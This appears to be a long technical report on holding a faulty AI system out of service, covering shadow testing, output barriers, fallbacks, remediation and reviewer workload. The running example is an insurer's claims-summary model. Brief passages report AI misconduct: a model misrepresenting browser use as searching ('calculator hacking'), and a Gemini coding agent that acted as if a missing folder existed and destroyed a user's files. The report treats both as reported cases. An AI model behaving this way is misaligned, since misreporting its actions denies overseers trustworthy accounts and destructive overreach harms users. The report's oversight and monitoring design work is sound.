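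Many AI systems answer the same request differently each time they receive it. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 runs by coding agents, in which the success rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even when the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words at random. In one of Jarmak's own comparisons, one configuration led another by 0.054, mostly because of a single task. After three repeats of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

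McNemar's test accounts for randomness that affects each claim separately, because such randomness would cause errors equally often in two equally good versions. It doesn't account for a disturbance that affects one version throughout, such as an overloaded server that cuts off long documents. This is a risk during a hold, because the previous version runs on the live service while the held version may run on spare machines with simulated tools.

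OpenAI faced a similar problem when predicting how new models would behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed a reply and had a new model write another. They then estimated how often the new model would misbehave in 20 ways. To find the source of their errors, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from when it was in service. Since the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any difference between the rewritten replies and the real ones had to come mainly from the test set-up.

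The set-up caused most of the largest errors. The worst concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2.

The insurer can run the same check by sending copies of the 500 claims to a second instance of the previous version, running on the same machines as the held version. If the previous version makes eight serious errors in live service and nine on the copies, the set-up is probably sound. If it makes 20 on the copies, the insurer should repair the set-up before it blames the update. Running each version three times on the same claims, the minimum that Jarmak suggests, would also show how much each version's results vary from run to run.

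The two versions must also receive identical input. Jarmak found that the pairing in one planned comparison of coding agents was invalid because one system would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original, even though the tasks had the same names.

### Conversations and multi-step tasks

A claims summary is easy to test on copied requests because each request gets a single answer. Conversations are harder to test this way because each reply influences what the user writes next. Suppose an insurer's chatbot is on hold, and the previous version asks a customer for a policy number. When the customer types it in, the held version receives a number it never asked for, though it might have answered the original question at once. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the outputs of the system under test don't affect its later inputs.

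The problem affects a large share of chatbot traffic. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million real chatbot exchanges, have more than one turn. In a test set of these longer conversations, removing the earlier turns made replies much worse on 58.7% of turns.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one model continues another's conversation. Language models helped simulated users whose requirements changed as they talked, and a model passed a scenario if its final answer respected everything the user had asked for. For pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, the study gave one model the other's conversation up to the final question. A held chatbot that receives copies of the fallback's conversations is also continuing another model's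 conversation.

Models that had failed on their own passed in 62.5% of cases when they took over another model's successful conversation, and models that had passed on their own failed in 60.4% of cases when they took over an unsuccessful one. The verdict never changed when a model took over its own earlier conversation. These figures cover only scenarios on which the models had disagreed, but they suggest that a held chatbot can look repaired merely because a good fallback handled the earlier part of the conversation.

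*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) points to one cause. In one group of its tests, most models did better with a fixed history written by GPT-5.5 than with a history of their own replies. Nearly all the improvement remained when the researchers removed the substance of GPT-5.5's replies and kept the user's messages. The models' own earlier replies had apparently been making their later ones worse. A held chatbot that never sees its own earlier replies avoids this problem until it returns to service.

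Copied conversations can still measure some faults well. In the study by Williams and colleagues, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7. Simulating further turns did not clearly improve results in early trials. The method was most useful when behaviour had changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, which often behaved like its predecessor, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall.

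Williams and colleagues counted faults that a grader could find in a single reply and compared successive models from one company. Chen and colleagues judged the result of a whole conversation and used models from several companies. During a hold, an organisation compares two versions of one system, so the distortion may be smaller than in *TurnFlow*. The organisation can reasonably use copied conversations to estimate how often a held chatbot gives forbidden advice, but they are poor evidence about a fault that builds up over many turns, as flattery can.

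The held system and the fallback diverge faster when an AI agent carries out a long task. If the held agent chooses a different action from the fallback at 5% of steps, only 36% of tasks are still on the same path after 20 steps. After the first difference, the held agent's input is a screen or a database that its own actions would not have produced.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests predict real success for agents that operate phone apps. In the usual test, the agent starts each step from a recorded, correct history, whatever it did at the step before. Scores on this test accounted for 47% of the variation between models in live task success. The paper also introduced a test in which the agent keeps its own earlier outputs and the test ends at the first action that differs from the recording. Scores on that test accounted for 93% of the variation. This suggests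 letting a held agent carry its own notes from step to step, and ending the comparison at the first action that differs from the fallback's.

Reviewers should judge that action by whether it would work, not by whether it matches the fallback's. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example in which two actions would succeed at a certain step, but the recording contains only one. One agent picks the recorded action 20% of the time and the other good action 70% of the time, so it succeeds in 90% of attempts. A second agent picks the recorded action 40% of the time and the other good action 10%, so it succeeds in only 50%. A test that counts matches with the recording ranks the second agent higher. Such a test can also understate how often an agent succeeds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that succeeded 12% of the time when judged against recordings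 and 36% on live websites.

Engineers can follow the held agent further by simulating what would have happened next. Williams and colleagues did this with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They used a second language model to simulate the response to each of the agent's tool calls, drawing on the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past responses and read-only access to live services. They then used another model to distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. When the simulator had none of these sources, the judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Few organisations will have such complete records.

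A release-after-review hold avoids simulation because the agent continues from the real result of each approved action. This is slow, but it shows how the held agent behaves over a whole task under supervision.

### Outcomes that the held system cannot alter

The missing feedback can be an advantage when a system predicts events, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to go into shock, and 40 of them would do so without early treatment. Doctors respond to the flags and prevent 20 of those cases. The hospital's records then show 20 correct warnings and 80 apparent false alarms, although the model was right about 40 patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model becoming the victim of its own success.

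A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't give them ECMO and they die, so the model appears to have been right. After engineers retrain it on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance for these patients.

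Measured accuracy can therefore be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients while still scoring well, and finds that a lower score after deployment may mean the model is helping. A hospital that holds a model because its accuracy has fallen may be holding one that works. If nobody acts on the predictions during the hold and accuracy then recovers, successful treatment probably caused the fall.

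Predictions that nobody acts on also produce better data for repairing the model. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Eskenazi reports on a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US hospital systems. Retraining a model after doctors had begun to act on it could make it worse, because the records now reflected both the patients' condition and the effects of the model's warnings. Other models were affected too. A warning that prevents sepsis may also prevent a death, which makes the same records less reliable for a model that predicts deaths.

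A hold removes this distortion only if the fallback does not make similar predictions. Scotland's health service faced this problem while preparing the fourth version of SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and might act on them, so the older version could alter the outcomes used to judge the newer one. Similarly, if a hospital holds a new sepsis model and returns the previous one to service, doctors will still treat many of the same patients early, and the outcomes will reflect the previous model's influence.

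Hiding useful warnings can harm patients. In the invented example, the 20 patients whom early treatment would have protected go into shock during the hold. A reviewer who sees a convincing warning about a patient still in danger should not just file it, so the hospital needs a rule for passing such warnings to the ward. It should also mark in the data the patients whose warnings it passes on, because the model has now influenced their care. The simulation study recommends this kind of tracking for every patient whose care a model has affected.

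The insurer has the opposite problem. Its summaries describe events that have already happened, so acting on them doesn't change whether they were right. But claimants' complaints about wrong payments used to help the insurer find errors, and during the hold it can learn little about the held version from them.

### Privacy and computing cost

Copying requests creates a second store of personal data and lets more people read it. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. They also removed identifying information automatically. Their results therefore best describe the remaining conversations, and they could have missed a fault that occurs mostly with attached files.

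The insurer will face the same trade-off. Its reviewers can probably judge a summary without the claimant's name, but not without the medical details or the amounts. The insurer can limit who opens the copies, delete them on a fixed date and record every claim it leaves out for privacy reasons. Public data is a weaker substitute when live data can't be used. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

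Running two versions on every request roughly doubles the computing cost. The insurer can avoid most of this increase by copying fewer claims. Its reviewers can judge 600 summaries a day, enough for both versions' summaries of 300 claims, and running the held version on 300 of the 2,000 daily claims adds only 15%. Running a second instance of the previous version to check the test set-up adds another 15%. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes a platform that similarly copies only the requests whose outputs it will log. Copying all 2,000 claims is worth the expense if software can compare the summaries, because the software would find about 120 claims a day that one version got wrong and the other got right.

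Uber's platform can also pause shadow versions when the live service is under pressure. This protects customers but leaves gaps in the evidence at the busiest times. If a storm brings the insurer thousands of claims in one afternoon and the held version is paused, reviewers won't see how it handles them. The insurer should at least store those requests, with their documents, and run the held version on them overnight.

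## Keeping held outputs away from downstream consumers

A hold depends on an output barrier, software that stores every output of the held system for review and delivers only those a person has approved.

### Where the barrier belongs

The barrier has to be at a point that every output passes through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for AI agents that manage servers, does this with network restrictions. The agent can reach a gateway and the model that drives it, but not the internet or the servers' control software, so all its actions go through the gateway. The insurer can do the same with permissions. The held version gets an account that can write only to a review store. The payment program reads from a separate table of released summaries that only the barrier can write to.

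Separate software has to block the held outputs, and it has to work however badly the held system behaves. An instruction in the system's prompt not to send anything is not enough, because a faulty system may not follow it.

If the reviewing service fails, the barrier should let nothing through. Two of Jarmak's own controls did the opposite. Scripts could bypass an approval queue when some of its components were missing, and a check meant to block certain code changes let them through when a program it needed wasn't installed.

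A barrier that closes on failure stops outputs whenever the reviewing service crashes, so the fallback must be able to run without that service. Staff must also be able to get the instructions for switching to the fallback during a crash. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns against storing emergency procedures in systems that depend on the failed infrastructure, and recommends that staff rehearse the procedures.

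Chat services usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, which makes outputs harder to hold. A safety check can stop some Claude models partway through an answer. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer, but a user may already have read it. A barrier therefore has to collect the complete output before anyone outside the review sees any of it.

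### Recording a rejection or preventing the next step

Suppose a reviewer rejects a summary, and the review software writes "rejected" beside it in the claims database. If the payment program reads the same row without checking that column, it pays the claim anyway. Jarmak calls this an advisory review, and uses the term "effective gate" for a review in which the reviewer's decision controls what can happen next. The insurer's review is a gate because the insurer uses separate tables, and a rejected summary never enters the one that the payment program reads.

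Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, see the evidence needed to judge it, decide without a forced default or an impossible workload, and be prepared to do the job. Permissions can give reviewers only the power to stop the action. To judge a summary, the insurer's reviewers also need the claim's documents.

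No study has validated the framework empirically. Jarmak also cites Ben Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. Jarmak says code review is easier because a reviewer can inspect the exact change and run tests before it takes effect. Checking a claims summary against its documents is probably closer to code review than to most of the decisions Green examined.

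An organisation can test whether its review holds back unapproved outputs by trying to make it fail. Jarmak recommends disabling each component the review depends on, in a contained environment, and then trying approvals, rejections, edits, timeouts and out-of-date approvals. The insurer could stop the reviewing service, leave one summary unreviewed past its deadline and edit another after approval. Each time, its engineers would check what the payment program received.

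### Write-audit-publish

Data engineers face a similar problem when they load new data into tables that many reports use. They solve it with write-audit-publish, in which a pipeline writes the new data somewhere consumers do not read, checks it there, and makes it available to them only if it passes. The software company lakeFS explains that this avoids the loss of trust that follows when a team publishes data and then has to withdraw it.

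According to lakeFS, engineers can publish data by copying rows from a staging table, merging a branch of the data, or changing a flag so that queries include the new rows. The flag is the riskiest choice for a hold, since any program that ignores it will also read the held rows.

Iceberg, a format for large tables, lets engineers write data to a production table in an unpublished state. Slides from Apache, the foundation behind the format, describe publication as a metadata-only change, so consumers get exactly the data that the auditors checked. But staff can also query the unpublished data, so the insurer would still need separate permissions to restrict access. A hold should keep its rejected outputs so that engineers can see what to repair, whereas the slides advise engineers to forget about data that fails the audit because Iceberg will eventually delete it.

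The audit is often a set of automatic checks, such as whether each value falls within an expected range. A summary with a plausible but wrong amount would pass. *Write Audit Publish pattern with interactive workflows* describes a version that involves a person. The software compiles a report of the differences between old and new data, pauses, and messages staff. The insurer could use that design for a nightly batch of summaries, but it would have to wait for the whole batch before releasing any of it.

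### How held outputs leak

The insurer can look for leaks by giving the held version an invented claim from a person whose name occurs nowhere else, leaving the summary unapproved, and searching its other systems for the name. Each leak path also needs its own check.

A cache, which stores recent answers for reuse, may still contain summaries that the faulty version wrote before the hold. If the cache looks up summaries by claim number alone, it will keep returning the old ones. The insurer should clear the cache when the hold starts and add the version number to the lookup. An engineer can check this by requesting the summary of a claim that the faulty version summarised an hour earlier and seeing which version wrote the summary that comes back.

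Gateways can store routes as well as answers. When a Claude model declines a request and another model answers, Anthropic's software sends later messages in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. A gateway that stores routes this way could keep sending an open chat to the held version after the hold begins, so testers should continue a conversation that began before the hold as well as start a new one.

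Retries are harder to see. If a summary fails to reach the payment program on Wednesday afternoon, a retry may deliver it that night, after the hold has started. Jarmak describes how Chubby, Google's system for deciding which process controls a resource, deals with late messages. Chubby numbers each grant of control, and the receiving server rejects any request that carries an old number. The insurer can number its periods of live service in the same way and have the payment program reject summaries from a period that has ended. Engineers can test this by delaying a message on a test system, starting a hold there, and then delivering the message.

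In a shared database, programs that should not see a held summary can often read it with a single query. To test for this, engineers should log in with the payment program's account and try to read an unapproved summary. The database should deny the request. They should repeat the test with every consumer's account, including those of reporting tools that people may not think of as consumers.

Held outputs can also reach downstream consumers more slowly, through logs. A nightly job might collect claims summaries to train a fraud model, which would then learn from the held version's errors. The insurer can label every logged output with its version and review status, and search each training set for outputs that lack approval. Anthropic already applies a strict rule to traffic on its most capable models. It keeps all of this traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes it in almost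 all cases. It does not train models on the traffic, and it logs all human access.

Reviewers' corrections are useful for training only if engineers can tell them apart from automatic edits. GitHub recommends recording who or what made each correction and whether to trust it.

Other AI agents may read a summary before it is finished. If a fraud-checking agent can read the held version's working notes, it can pass a wrong amount from them to the payment program in its own report, and the barrier will not detect it. The insurer should list everything each agent can read, then run the fraud agent on the invented claim and search its input and its report for the name.

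Software can't fully prevent staff from passing on held outputs. When a claimant phones, for example, a reviewer trying to help might read the answer from the review screen or paste it into an email. Microsoft limits this risk by requiring employees who review flagged content from the Azure OpenAI service to use secure workstations and get a manager's approval for each access request. The insurer can disable copying and display "not approved" across the screen. It can also search outgoing emails and claim notes for long phrases that match held summaries, though this will miss anything a reviewer paraphrases or says on the phone.

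### What consumers receive instead

The table compares the fallbacks using the earlier figures of $300 a day for a worker and $15 for each day a claim waits. It assumes a person needs half an hour to write a summary.

| Fallback | Delay | Cost to the insurer | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Almost none | Computing | Its own errors return, about 32 serious ones a day, and it may handle changed requests badly |
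| Simpler rule, such as paying small claims from the amount on the form | None for claims that fit the rule | Engineers' time to write and test it | It fails on unusual claims, and dishonest claimants can learn it |
| Human work | Hours or days | 125 people for 2,000 claims, or $37,500 a day | Hurried or unpractised staff make errors that nobody is measuring |
| Delayed answer | Until review or the end of the hold | $30,000 on the first day and $60,000 on the second, as claims pile up | Missed legal deadlines, and a backlog that outlasts the hold |
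| Explicit notice that no summary is available | None for the notice | Little at first, then calls from claimants | A program may misread the notice as an answer |

An organisation can combine these options. The insurer could return the previous version to service, assign injury claims to people, and send a notice when neither can handle a claim.

A program may misinterpret a notice that an output is being held. When a Claude model declines a request, for example, Anthropic's software returns a normal response, not an error, and marks it as a refusal. The content may be empty. A program that checks only for errors would treat this as a successful answer, and a payment program might read an empty summary as a claim for $0. Engineers should test the notice with every consumer before relying on it.

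Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a fallback for individual requests. From its launch in June 2026, when classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users each time. The fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions. It was not a hold, because Fable 5 still answered most requests directly and no reviewer had to approve its answers.

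If a model refuses a request and the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal instead of an answer, so Anthropic tells developers to reserve enough fallback capacity for the refusals they expect. A hold moves all the traffic to the fallback at once, so a fallback built for 5% of requests would need 20 times the capacity.

Sorting requests can also catch harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledged that when it redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, a new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. A September update was due to cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Similarly, if an insurer holds only one class of claims but defines that class too broadly, many claims that the held version would have summarised well go to a worse fallback.

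Fallbacks also make measurements harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one index, so the index's published score reflected both models. The insurer's complaint rate during a hold would likewise reflect the combined work of people, rules and software. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. The insurer also needs to record which summaries come from people or simple rules.

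### Releasing an approved output

In a release-after-review hold, the software must release the same output the reviewer read. Suppose a reviewer approves a summary at ten o'clock and the payment program requests it at eleven. If the software responds by running the held version again, it may produce a different summary that nobody has checked.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* prevents this with a hash, a short code that is computed from the content and changes if any character changes. The approval expires, and it applies only to an action with the same hash. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the whole request when the review starts and carries out the saved copy after approval. The insurer's hash should cover the summary, the claim number, the recipient and the documents behind the summary. If a reviewer corrects the text, the approval must apply to the corrected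 version.

**Delivering an output exactly once** is hard. Suppose the barrier sends an approved summary and crashes before recording that it did. After restarting, it can't tell whether the summary arrived. If it doesn't resend the summary, the claimant may never be paid, and if it does, the claimant may be paid twice.

The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same every time the barrier resends the same approved output. The payment program keeps a list of the keys it has acted on. When a key arrives again, the program returns the earlier result without paying again. A new key for each attempt would allow double payment, and a key made from the claim number alone would block a legitimate second payment on the same claim.

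Some consumers can't check keys. Jarmak tested this case by killing a program just after it had requested that a code change go live and before it had recorded making the request. After restarting, a simple version repeated the request and reported success. A guarded version, which had logged the planned request beforehand, found no recorded result, so it stopped and asked a person to check. The insurer's letter service should also stop and ask a person to check if it can't determine whether a letter went out.

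**Expiry** prevents the release of answers that were right when the held version wrote them but have since gone out of date. While a summary of an insurance claim waits for review, the claimant may upload a repair bill or withdraw the claim. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions, makes each approval valid once, for one exact action. Its software checks that the approval is still current before the action goes ahead. If it can't establish the facts, it denies the action or asks for a fresh review. The insurer can compare the claim's documents at release with those the held version used, and request a new summary if they differ.

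Each kind of output also needs a time limit that suits its use. A claims summary may stay useful for days, but a chatbot's reply is probably worthless after ten minutes and a proposed trade after a few seconds. If the fallback has already answered, the barrier should not release a second answer as if it were the first. If a reviewed summary arrives after the payment program has acted on the fallback's summary, it is a correction, and somebody has to decide whether the difference between the two summaries matters.

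Consumers need to know when an answer is being held for review. In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the caller receives a message that approval is pending, with an identifier and an estimated wait, and can do other work in the meantime. If the reviewer refuses, the caller gets the reason. Claimants need the same information in plain words, for instance that a person is checking their claim and they should hear back by Thursday. The insurer should base that date on the current length of its review queue, because missing a promised date will bring more phone calls than giving a later one.

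### Outputs delivered before the hold

A hold does not affect outputs that consumers already have. Suppose the insurer acts three days late, as in the earlier example. The update goes live on Monday morning, and the hold begins on Wednesday evening. By then the payment program has 6,000 suspect summaries, about 360 of them with serious errors. It pays each claim two days after it receives the summary, so it has already paid Monday's 2,000 claims and will pay Tuesday's on Thursday.

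The insurer has to find the first and last affected outputs. If every summary carries a version number, the first is easy to find, even if the update reached only some claims at first. The last is the final one that a consumer received, which may have arrived after the hold officially began because of caches and retries. The payment program's record of what it received is better evidence for this than the held version's record of what it sent.

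Without version numbers, or if the claims themselves changed, reviewers have to search past summaries for the day the errors began. Suppose the rate of serious errors jumped from 1.6% to 6% on an unknown day in the past 32. Reviewers can sample 400 summaries from the middle of the period, where they should find about 6 serious errors if the fault had not yet begun and about 24 if it had. Each check halves the period, so five checks find the day. Reviewers therefore read 2,000 summaries instead of the 64,000 the system produced, which takes ten reviewers just over three days. If errors rose gradually, there is no single first day, and the insurer should choose an early date to be safe.

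The most urgent task is to stop payments that have not yet gone out. Pausing all 4,000 could cost up to $60,000 a day. If the previous version still works, the insurer can pause fewer. It runs that version on all 6,000 claims overnight, and software flags those where the two versions' summaries disagree. At the rate found in the earlier paired comparison, it should flag about 360 claims, about 240 of them still unpaid. Pausing those 240 costs $3,600 a day.

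Reviewers can then read the 360 delivered summaries in less than a day, instead of all 6,000 in ten days. About 312 are probably wrong. In the other 48, the previous version made the mistake, so the payment can go ahead. Reviewers should also sample the claims on which the versions agreed, where about 48 shared errors probably remain. There will be many more if a change in the claims caused the fault. If the software can't finish before Thursday's payments, the insurer should pause all of them until it does.

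*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for starting with a quick, narrow repair. In 1,130 comparisons between two plans for repairing harm by an AI agent, people tended to prefer fast, tightly targeted plans to more thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The incidents were also invented, and a claimant who was wrongly refused might care more about thoroughness.

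The insurer should immediately notify the people who run the payment program and the letter service, because their software may still be acting on the errors. It should tell claimants once it knows what was wrong with their claims. Warning all 6,000 claimants would alarm roughly 5,640 people whose summaries contained no serious error, though the law may require wider notice in some cases.

For unpaid claims, the insurer can withdraw the wrong summary, replace it and let the payment go out. Among the 2,000 claims already paid or refused, reviewers should find about 104 errors. Wrongly refused claims come first, since those claimants may be putting off a repair or letting an appeal deadline pass. Underpaid claimants get the difference. Overpayments are harder to correct, because a claimant may have spent the money in good faith, and recovering a small sum can cost more than the sum itself.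 The insurer could choose not to recover overpayments below a set amount.

A hold can't take back letters that have already been sent. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email. If a letter was wrong, a second one should refer to it, say what was wrong and give the correct decision.

Vanlightly also recommends logs where engineers add corrections without overwriting earlier entries. If the insurer overwrote the incorrect summaries in its database, it could no longer show why the payment program had paid what it did. The correction must also reach anything derived from the original. Jarmak warns that removing a source record can leave the same information in summaries, caches and search indexes. For the insurer, derived data might include a monthly forecast of claims costs or a fraud model trained on that week's data.

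The held version should not carry out these repairs. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move some files. The agent failed to create the new folder, continued as if the folder existed, and destroyed the files by trying to move them there. When the user asked for them back, the agent searched for the folder that had never existed. The insurer's faulty version could likewise repeat its original misreading in the correction letters, so people should write those letters or check every one.

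## Giving reviewers enough work and not too much

Reviewers can keep up with a hold only if they judge outputs at least as fast as the outputs arrive. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this balance with a few quantities. The arrival rate λ is the number of outputs that join the review queue each day. The service rate μ is the number that one reviewer can judge in a day. With *n* reviewers, the utilisation is

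ρ = λ / (*n* × μ),

which is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up. If ρ is above 1, the queue grows for as long as the hold lasts.

The insurer would need 34 reviewers for a release-after-review hold on all its summaries. With ten, the backlog would grow by 1,400 a day. After five days, 7,000 summaries would be waiting, almost twelve days of work for them even if no new claims arrived.

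This backlog remains after engineers repair the system. If they fix the held version on the fifth day, the insurer should discard the 7,000 old summaries and have the repaired version write new ones. Otherwise reviewers would spend more than two working weeks correcting the output of a version no longer in use.

Little's law connects the length of a queue to the waiting time. In any queue that is stable over the long run,

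*L* = λ × *W*,

where *L* is the average number of outputs waiting and *W* is the average wait. The insurer can use the law to decide how long to let the queue get. Suppose a summary goes out of date after two days. Reviewers finish 600 a day, so a two-day wait corresponds to a queue of 600 × 2 = 1,200 summaries. Anything that joins behind the 1,200th will be out of date before a reviewer reaches it. The software should send those claims to the fallback at once, so that claimants don't wait two days for nothing.

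### Why reviewers need slack

Thirty-four reviewers would be enough on an average day, but they would be busy 98% of the time. They can judge 2,040 summaries a day, only 40 more than usually arrive. If a storm brings 2,400 claims in one day, 360 summaries are left that evening, and the reviewers need nine days to catch up because they can judge only 40 extra a day. Forty reviewers would finish the storm's claims the same day.

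Outputs also arrive unevenly within a day. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait in a queue with a single server, where each output arrives at random and independently of the others:

*W* = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*²) / 2 × *m*.

Here *m* is the average time needed to judge one output, and *v* measures how much that time varies (its standard deviation divided by *m*).

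Suppose only one specialist can judge certain injury claims, each claim takes 8 minutes, so the specialist can judge 60 a day, and *v* is 1. If 50 claims arrive a day, the specialist is busy 83% of the time, ρ / (1 − ρ) is 5, and a claim waits 40 minutes on average. At 57 claims a day, the specialist is busy 95% of the time, ρ / (1 − ρ) is 19, and the average wait nearly quadruples to about two and a half hours. At 59 claims a day, the average wait is almost a full working day.

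The wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every claim took exactly 8 minutes, the wait at 83% utilisation would be 20 minutes. If 95% of claims took 5 minutes and the other 5% took 65, the average review time would still be 8 minutes, but the wait would be 73 minutes. Giving the long claims to another reviewer would therefore shorten the wait for the claims behind them.

Sharing one queue between reviewers also shortens the wait, because whoever is free takes the next summary. When ten reviewers share a queue, each summary waits at most a tenth as long as it would for one specialist at the same utilisation. At 83% utilisation, that is at most 4 minutes. The insurer should split the queue by type of claim only where the work needs a specialist.

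In a review-only hold, the insurer decides how many summaries join the queue. A sample of 500 a day keeps its ten reviewers 83% busy. How long a summary waits hardly matters here, but reviewers have to finish the sample. If they run out of time, they will probably skip the longest claims, which may well contain more errors. Suppose the 500 summaries contain 30 serious errors, and reviewers skip 50 long ones that contain 10 of those errors. They would find 20 errors in 450 summaries, or 4.4%, when the true rate is 6%.

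Reviewers can spend the remaining 17% of their time on second opinions, seeded errors and claims that take longer than expected. On a quiet day, they can fill spare time with stored claims to stay in practice.

### Choosing which outputs to read

During a review-only hold, reviewers need to measure how often the system makes errors and find errors that engineers can learn from. A random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection, is right for measurement because its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all outputs. But it is a slow way to find errors, since if 2% of summaries are faulty, reviewers read about 49 sound ones for every faulty one.

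A risk-based sample concentrates on outputs that look suspicious. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this approach to find misuse. Claude assesses each conversation after replying and gives it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

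Even at this low rate, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would flag 100,000 of them, which could fill a review queue. The number of flagged conversations is also a poor measure of misuse, because it includes these false alarms and leaves out 22% of what the stronger classifier finds.

A stratified sample can serve both purposes. The insurer divides its claims into classes, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and reads a larger share of the riskier class. Suppose 400 of its 2,000 daily claims involve injury.

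| Class | Claims | Summaries read | Serious errors found | Claims each summary stands for | Estimated errors among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 400 | 260 | 39 | 400 / 260 ≈ 1.54 | 60 |
| Other | 1,600 | 240 | 9 | 1,600 / 240 ≈ 6.67 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 48 | | 120 |

Reviewers found 48 errors in 500 summaries, or 9.6%. This overstates the true rate, because injury claims make up more than half of the sample but only a fifth of the traffic. To correct for this, the insurer counts each error once for every claim its summary represents, which gives an estimate of 120 errors in 2,000 claims, or 6%.

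A simple random sample of 500 would have contained about 30 errors, so the stratified sample gives engineers 18 more to study. It loses almost no precision. The standard error of the estimated rate is 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for the simple random sample.

The insurer can focus review too heavily on injury claims. If reviewers read all 400 injury summaries and only 100 of the others, each of those 100 stands for 16 claims, and one extra error among them changes the estimated error rate by 0.8 percentage points. Reweighting also cannot account for outputs that had no chance of selection. If reviewers read only summaries with a confidence score below some limit, the insurer cannot estimate the error rate above it from their reviews. Reviewers therefore need to read a few summaries from every class, including those that look safe.

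Yorke (2026) used the same correction in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI in public services. GPT-4o sorted questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke drew a sample of 1,200 from the full collection of 9,061, taking 60 from most topics so that rare ones were not lost. Questions about government operations made up 17.4% of the collection but 5% of the sample, so each sampled question on that topic counts about three and a half times in the estimates of how common the topics were.

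### How routing changes the reviewers' workload

Yorke also tested how many answers a fixed rule would send to reviewers. Eight versions of the set-up used the same model with different instructions, some of which included examples or told it to reason before answering. Their accuracy, measured against topics assigned by human coders, varied only between 68.2% and 70.3%. When Yorke flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight versions.

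At those shares, an insurer with 2,000 summaries a day would send either 18 or 820 of them to review. Ten reviewers would have almost nothing to do in the first case and more than they could manage in the second, though the system was about equally accurate in both.

Flagging 0.9% of answers also sends too few to reviewers to catch most errors. About 30% of the 1,200 answers, or roughly 360, differed from the human coders' answers. The rule would flag about 11, so even if all 11 were wrong, about 350 wrong answers would go out without review.

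The range is wide partly because of how the software extracted the score. It took the model's probability for a topic at one point in the output. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer, and the score then didn't measure confidence in the answer. Yorke only calculated which answers the rule would have flagged. No reviewers took part, so the study can't show how many errors they would have corrected.

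Sending only disagreements to reviewers would not have solved the problem either. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. Comparing the insurer's two versions would miss shared errors like those on the 191 questions.

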